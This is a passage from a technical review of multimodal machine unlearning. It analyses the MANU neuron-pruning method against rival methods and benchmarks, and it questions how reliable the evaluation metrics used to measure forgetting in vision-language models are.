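On LLaVA at 15 percent, gradient ascent reduced Forget Set accuracy more than MANU did, to 40.93 percent against 42.05. But it did much more damage elsewhere, leaving accuracy at 40.43 percent on retained people and 40.36 percent on real celebrities, compared with 46.86 and 50.42 percent for MANU. On Idefics2, gradient difference also removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than MANU but harmed performance on the Retain Set far more.

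Two of the comparisons with NPO are especially useful because both methods ended with almost the same accuracy on retained people. At 10 percent forgetting on LLaVA, Retain Set accuracy was 44.81 percent after NPO and 44.89 percent after MANU, but Forget Set accuracy was 47.40 percent after NPO and 38.36 percent after MANU. The Forget Set difference is about 45 of some 500 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 15 percent forgetting, the Retain Set scores were 46.84 and 46.86 percent, and MANU's Forget Set score was 3.5 points lower.

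The table leaves out Idefics2 at 5 percent because some of the published numbers look like copying errors. The Test Set and Retain Set accuracies for the vanilla model, gradient ascent and KL minimization all match LLaVA's to two decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence across six scores. The paper also gives two results for MANU on Idefics2 at 10 percent. The main results list 37.01 percent on the Forget Set, which is the figure used here, while the pruning-ratio test lists 36.49 in a row that repeats the results for 15 percent.

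MANU does more collateral damage on other tasks than on multiple choice. With 5 percent to forget, it lowered LLaVA's factuality grade from 6.78 to 3.27 for forgotten people, but also from 6.41 to 4.45 for retained people, a large loss for people the method should have left alone. On the larger LLaVA-13B, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points on the Forget Set and by 8.9 points on real celebrities, from 68.89 to 59.97 percent. NPO did almost the same damage on real celebrities, lowering accuracy to 59.83 percent.

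MANU scored slightly higher than NPO on three general tests of multimodal ability, but clearly lower than the vanilla model. After LLaVA had unlearned 5 percent of the profiles, its score on MIA-Bench was 64.02 with MANU and 63.44 with NPO, down from 69.60. On the other two tests, MM-Vet and MMStar, MANU led NPO by less than half a point. MANU usually ranks first or second. Liu and colleagues say it does so consistently across all datasets and tasks, but at 10 percent forgetting on LLaVA it came third for both factuality and fill-in-the-blank accuracy on celebrities.

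As in the 2024 paper, the results tables include no retrained model to show what complete forgetting would look like, although the heat maps do include one.

### Pruning more than 2 percent

Liu and colleagues also pruned 5 and 10 percent of the neurons. For LLaVA with 10 percent of the profiles to forget, multiple-choice accuracy changed as follows:

| Neurons pruned | Forget Set (%) | Retain Set (%) | Real celebrities (%) |
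|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.15 | 46.68 | 51.80 |
| 2% | 38.36 | 44.89 | 48.02 |
| 5% | 37.79 | 41.60 | 45.04 |
| 10% | 34.81 | 34.22 | 43.10 |

Raising the share of pruned neurons from 2 to 10 percent lowered the Forget Set score by another 3.6 points and the Retain Set score by another 10.7. The total losses were then 14.3 and 12.5 points, so most of the selectivity had gone. This is consistent with a ranking that is informative near the top and much less so further down.

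Idefics2 tolerated heavier pruning better. With 10 percent of its neurons pruned, it lost 24.2 points on the Forget Set and 11.8 on the Retain Set. LLaVA's results were worse on fill-in-the-blank questions than on multiple-choice ones. When 5 percent of the profiles were to be forgotten, pruning 5 percent of its neurons lowered accuracy more for the people it should remember (from 27.83 to 10.02 percent) than for those it should forget (from 25.81 to 13.54 percent).

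Liu and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, writing that MANU has yet to reach an optimal balance between forgetting and utility. They call their work "a preliminary study" of the benefits of treating the two kinds of input separately. They tested MANU only on invented profiles added by fine-tuning, and leave harmful outputs, copyrighted material and text-only benchmarks to later work. They also caution that word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L can give a false sense of privacy, and that MANU still needs testing against attacks that try to recover the removed knowledge.

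### Neuron selection or a difference in data?

To support the claim of balance, Liu and colleagues split the LLaVA results by type of question. Gradient ascent and gradient difference strongly lowered accuracy on picture questions about forgotten people, but lowered it much less on text-only ones. KL minimization and NPO also lowered accuracy more on picture questions. MANU lowered accuracy on both types by similar amounts. These results appear only as bar charts, so there are no published numbers for the gaps.

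However, the methods did not learn from the same data. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier methods as unlearning "using exclusively multimodal inputs", while MANU computes its scores from both picture questions and text-only questions. A method that used no text-only questions about Lena had less opportunity to remove what the model recalls from her name. MANU's balance could come from using both kinds of question, and the choice of neurons might add little.

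The same difference affects the headline scores, because they average the two kinds of question. A method that cut accuracy by 12 points on questions with pictures and left it unchanged on text-only questions would show an average fall of 6 points. Part of MANU's lead over NPO in the matched comparisons may therefore come from text-only questions, which NPO wasn't trained on. The published results can't show how large that part is.

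The most informative control would be to run gradient difference and NPO on the same mix of picture and text-only questions that MANU uses, stop each when its Retain Set accuracy matches MANU's, and score the two kinds of question separately. If the gap between pictures and text disappeared, the data mix would be enough to explain MANU's balance, but if it remained, the case for pruning would be much stronger.

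A further control would keep the pruning and the mixed data but drop the comparison between the two kinds of input. Liu and colleagues note that Pochinkov and Schoots had already used selective neuron pruning for unlearning in transformers, so a simpler rule is easy to construct. It could rank neurons by their average activation on all forget questions divided by their average on all retained ones, and zero the top 2 percent, the same share that MANU prunes. Pruning randomly chosen neurons would show how much damage any pruning of this size causes. MANU's four measures would be justified if they produced more forgetting than the simpler rule at the same Retain Set accuracy. The test that leaves out one measure at a time can't establish this, because every version still compares the two kinds of input.

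## How other researchers tested and challenged the approach

### Forgetting the face and keeping the facts

In February 2025, the month MANU appeared, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) proposed a different goal in *MMUnlearner*. They want the model to stop recognising a person in pictures but keep what it knows about that person in text. Such a model would fail to identify Lena Forsberg from her photograph but still answer "Oslo" when asked in text where she lives. Zheyuan Liu would count that as imbalanced unlearning.

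The right goal depends on the request. Someone who asks a company to delete her personal data wants her salary and address gone however a user asks for them, so a model that still reveals them in response to text questions would not satisfy her. Removing only the model's ability to recognize someone makes sense when the facts are legitimately public and the concern is being identified from a photo. For example, a model could reasonably answer questions about a senator's voting record but be unable to identify her in a stranger's holiday photograph.

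MMUnlearner applies gradient ascent only to selected weights, and trains on retained data at the same time. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, a later comparison of methods, give a selection rule equivalent to

$$\frac{S(\text{forget})}{S(\text{keep}) + \epsilon} \ge \beta .$$

Here $S$ is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to one weight, which estimates how much that weight matters to a set of examples. MANU uses a similar ratio for neurons. But MMUnlearner treats text-only questions about Lena as data to keep, whereas MANU treats them as data to forget. MMUnlearner will therefore tend to leave a weight unchanged if it supports her facts under both kinds of input.

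### Asking for the same fact in two ways

*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model forgets the same fact in both text-only questions and questions with a picture. Like MLLMU-Bench, it covers 500 invented people and 153 real ones, and it uses the same three tasks. Each fact appears in both forms, and the scores include measures of how consistently the model forgets or retains it across the two.

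Wang and colleagues unlearned 5, 10 and 15 percent of the invented profiles in LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared three kinds of training data. They reported that text-only unlearning worked best on text-only tests and multimodal unlearning worked best on multimodal tests. Zheyuan Liu's experiment had shown this pattern only on multiple-choice questions.

Training on a mixture of both kinds of data improved forgetting under both, using ordinary methods and without selecting neurons. This strengthens the suspicion that some of MANU's balance comes from its mixed data. However, weighting the two losses very unequally made training unstable and unlearning worse.

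The ranking of methods also changed on UMU-Bench. KL minimization was among the strongest at removing knowledge, especially in long answers, although it had removed relatively little in Liu's tests.

### Paths through the layers

MANU scores each neuron separately. Li and colleagues object that information passes through many layers before it reaches the answer, so a neuron's importance depends on the neurons before and after it. Their method, MIP-Editor, looks for a path of neurons with at least one in each layer. It works forward through the layers and, in each, picks the neuron that most raises the score of the path chosen so far. For text-only questions, the score is

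$$\mathrm{IGI} = \sum_{n} \tilde{w}_n \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{l} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\tilde{w}\right)}{\partial w_l}.$$

$F$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $\tilde{w}$ holds the normal activations of the neurons on the path. The method raises these activations from zero in $m$ steps and adds up how strongly the probability responds at each step. A second path runs through the image encoder, where the score uses squared gradients of the log-probability.

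MIP-Editor then zeroes the neurons on both paths and retrains only those neurons. The retraining pushes the model's internal representation of forget questions in a random direction and keeps its representation of retained questions close to the original. It also includes ordinary training on the retained answers.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly on MLLMU-Bench, with 5 percent of the profiles to forget. These are the multiple-choice accuracies:

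| Model and method | Forget, picture (%) | Retain, picture (%) | Forget, text (%) | Retain, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, vanilla | 39.20 | 37.72 | 49.60 | 47.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MANU | 36.00 | 34.47 | 30.80 | 34.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MIP-Editor | 4.80 | 58.19 | 9.60 | 36.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, vanilla | 56.80 | 51.56 | 50.40 | 52.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MANU | 56.00 | 52.11 | 48.80 | 52.19 |
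| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MIP-Editor | 38.40 | 47.22 | 36.80 | 47.34 |

On LLaVA, MANU had almost no effect on the Forget Set, where the model lost about one correct answer on picture questions and two on text-only questions, out of about 125 of each. Zheyuan Liu's team had reported a fall of 10.5 points for the same model and the same share of profiles. On Qwen, MANU's forgetting was far from balanced, cutting accuracy by 18.8 points on text-only questions but by only 3.2 on picture questions. It also lowered picture accuracy just as much for people the model was supposed to remember. Li and colleagues do not give the share of neurons they pruned for MANU, which makes the difference between the two LLaVA results hard to explain.

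MIP-Editor removed much more, but it removed too much, since Qwen's accuracy fell to 4.80 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Accuracy on retained picture questions rose from 37.72 to 58.19 percent, probably because of extra training on retained answers.

This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using paths, because MIP-Editor retrains the model and MANU doesn't. When Li and colleagues pruned the paths on Qwen without retraining, accuracy with pictures on the people the model was meant to forget was 43.60 percent, higher than before unlearning. When they applied the random-direction training to the whole model, accuracy on the data to be forgotten fell to 8.00 percent, but accuracy on the data to be retained also fell, to 14.65 percent. The paths therefore seem to help mainly by limiting the damage from retraining.

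Another test kept only the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and switched off the rest. Path-based selection restored the model's answers with about 512 neurons per layer, while point-by-point selection needed about 8,000. The paths therefore contain much of what the model needs to answer questions about both retained and forgotten people. MANU selects neurons that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, so those neurons should not be enough to run the model on their own.

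MIP-Editor's results were less stable on CLEAR, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with generated portraits. On Qwen, it cut picture accuracy from 72.34 to 3.19 percent for forgotten people, but also from 73.42 to 24.05 percent for retained people. Huo and colleagues had warned that CLEAR's portraits of the same person are not consistent enough for stable learning. Li and colleagues treat the CLEAR results as supplementary.

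### How much forgetting carries over

The August 2026 benchmark by Chunlin Liu and colleagues, called UNLINK-VL, puts numbers on the transfer between text and pictures. These are the accuracies on facts that Qwen3-VL-8B should forget, before and after NPO training of all its weights:

| Training | Tested with a picture (%) | Tested with words alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Text-only unlearning | 71.0 | 49.8 |
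| Multimodal unlearning | 45.2 | 62.9 |

Forgetting was incomplete in every test, and weaker when the test used a different kind of input from the one used for unlearning. Accuracy on retained facts fell by similar amounts in both runs, from just over 80 percent to between 66.1 and 69.8 percent. General damage therefore can't explain why forgetting varied with the kind of input, although it might have in Zheyuan Liu's 2024 comparison.

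Chunlin Liu and colleagues compared the two directions by expressing each drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. Across four methods, each with full and partial fine-tuning, forgetting was on average 21.2 percentage points weaker when it had to carry over from text to pictures, and 12.2 points weaker from pictures to text. MANU addresses the smaller gap, from pictures to text, but the researchers did not test it.

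Models also still answered many indirect questions about the facts they were meant to forget. Accuracy stayed between 53.8 and 77.0 percent on reworded questions and between 50.7 and 65.2 percent on questions that required combining two facts.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *OFFSIDE*, had found a similar weakness with rumours about 80 sports players. Text-only unlearning failed on rumours that involved pictures, and much of the apparent forgetting came from general damage to the model. The unlearned rumours were also easy to recover, so a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information.

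### When the model can still name the person

Most benchmarks test a list of answers, although a deletion request concerns a person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* that a model has not forgotten someone if it can still identify her from the traces that remain. They base this on European and Californian privacy law, which defines personal information by its link to an identifiable individual. By that standard, removing only the model's ability to recognize Lena visually would not be enough.

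Their benchmark has 60 invented people, each with 24 images that include faces, fingerprints and documents. The models learned the profiles thoroughly, so an unlearning method had plenty to remove. On three sizes of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on direct questions about the five people to be forgotten rose from between 8 and 15 percent to 98.57 percent.

MANU removed none of it. Accuracy on direct questions stayed at 98.57 percent on all three models. Scores for naming the person, linking two pieces of evidence about her and working out her relations stayed within 2.5 points of the vanilla model's. Sun and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a person is spread widely rather than held in a small set of neurons specific to one kind of input. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because MANU might have pruned too few neurons or the wrong ones.

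MMUnlearner better separated forgotten people from retained ones. A version that changed only the language model lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's direct accuracy to 44.76 percent for forgotten people and 93.68 percent for retained ones. But among facts that the vanilla model knew in both directions, the unlearned model could still identify the person from the fact every time, though it could give the fact from the person only 40 percent of the time. Such a model might fail to give Lena's address but still say who lives there.

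### Ten methods under one protocol

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues re-ran ten methods on MLLMU-Bench with 10 percent of the profiles to be forgotten. They do not name the base model for this comparison. They chose from three settings for MANU (pruning values of 2, 5 and 10) and from 27 settings for each of four other methods.

The table gives their composite scores for forgetting, utility and overall performance, where higher is better. The last two columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained people and the probability the model assigns to the answers it should forget.

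| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overall | Retain: choice (%) | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.622 | 36.74 | 0.499 |
| Retain-only | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.638 | 41.47 | 0.254 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.627 | 33.30 | 0.469 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.647 | 25.27 | 0.489 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.647 | 0.85 | 0.168 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.630 | 23.66 | 0.345 |
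| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.632 | 28.13 | 0.190 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.574 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

MANU had the lowest forget quality of all ten methods, slightly below that of the model that had forgotten nothing. Its utility was the third highest, as one would expect if MANU had changed the model little.

However, the forget-quality score barely reflects true forgetting, since the vanilla and retain-only models score only 0.009 apart. It averages five components: one for the benchmark's own tasks, one for answer probability, and three that compare distributions or relative likelihoods of answers. The vanilla model does better than the retain-only model on four of the five. Two of these four measure distance from a retain-only reference, and the retain-only model is farther from it than the vanilla model. A model compared with itself would be at distance zero, so the reference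 was presumably a different training run, and differences between runs must be large.

Answer probability is the exception, falling from 0.499 in the vanilla model to 0.254 in the retain-only model. MANU produced about 12 percent of that drop, NPO 63 percent and MIP-Editor only 4 percent. Gradient difference and MMUnlearner pushed the probability below 0.254, making the right answers less likely than in a model that had never seen them.

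The overall ranking is also unreliable. Gradient difference tied for first place even though its multiple-choice accuracy on retained people had dropped to 0.85 percent, far below chance. Its average stayed high because it kept most of its general abilities. MIP-Editor, which shared first place, left multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten people at 40.82 percent, slightly above the vanilla model's 38.78, and so did not reproduce the large effect seen in Li and colleagues' experiments.

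Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by the average of forget quality and utility, using the same questions they later used to report results. They warn that this can make the scores optimistic. It may also have limited how much MANU forgot. Heavier pruning might have removed more, but they would have rejected it if utility fell by more than the forgetting score rose, and that score is insensitive.

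The composite also leaves out the kind of forgetting MANU was meant to improve, because text-only questions count towards robustness rather than forget quality. On those questions, MANU scored 0.588, between the vanilla model's 0.574 and the retain-only model's 0.611. This is a change in the right direction, but the whole range is again small. MMUnlearner scored 0.656, which suggests that it damaged the textual knowledge it was supposed to protect.

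After pruning with MANU, the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's free-form answers and the reference answers unexpectedly rose, from 0.242 to 0.402 for people the model should forget and from 0.231 to 0.430 for people it should remember. Pruning can't teach a model new facts, so it probably changed the length or style of the answers.

The vanilla model in Chen and colleagues' test may have had little to forget. The retain-only model correctly answered 36.73 percent of multiple-choice questions about people it had never seen, only two points fewer than the vanilla model. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in existing benchmarks often fail to memorise the target facts during the first round of fine-tuning. This weakens Chen and colleagues' result as evidence against MANU. Sun and colleagues' result doesn't have this problem, because their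 models had learned nearly all the facts.

### Which scores can detect knowledge

Chen and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on six datasets, three with the target facts and three without, at five learning rates each. This produced 15 models trained on the facts and 15 trained without them. For each metric, they calculated how often it indicated more knowledge in a model from the first group than in one from the second. A score of 1 means the metric separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance.

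| Metric | Separation |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.604 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.626 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 |
| BLEU, another word-overlap score | 0.910 |
| Answer probability | 0.924 |
| KS test, which compares distributions with a retain-only model | 0.991 |

With only 15 models in each group, 0.604 is hard to distinguish from chance. Some models trained at low learning rates may have seen the facts without learning them, in which case a low score would be correct. But the better metrics still separated the groups, so exposure had a measurable effect that the multiple-choice test mostly failed to detect.

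This weakens the main results from both of Zheyuan Liu's papers, which rely heavily on multiple choice. MANU's best result, the 10.8-point fall on LLaVA's Forget Set at 10 percent forgetting, is probably not noise, because it is large and selective, but multiple choice alone can't establish that the model lost the facts. The ROUGE-L results are stronger evidence. GPT-4o's factuality grades also showed selective forgetting in that experiment, and the audit did not cover them, so it does not weaken that evidence.

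In *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) also describe current evaluation practice as inconsistent. Liu shares some of these concerns. In a 2026 survey, Sarwar, Roy Dipta, Liu and Patil write that pruning depends on precise localization and on the model having spare capacity. They also consider evaluation and robustness still weak across multimodal unlearning.
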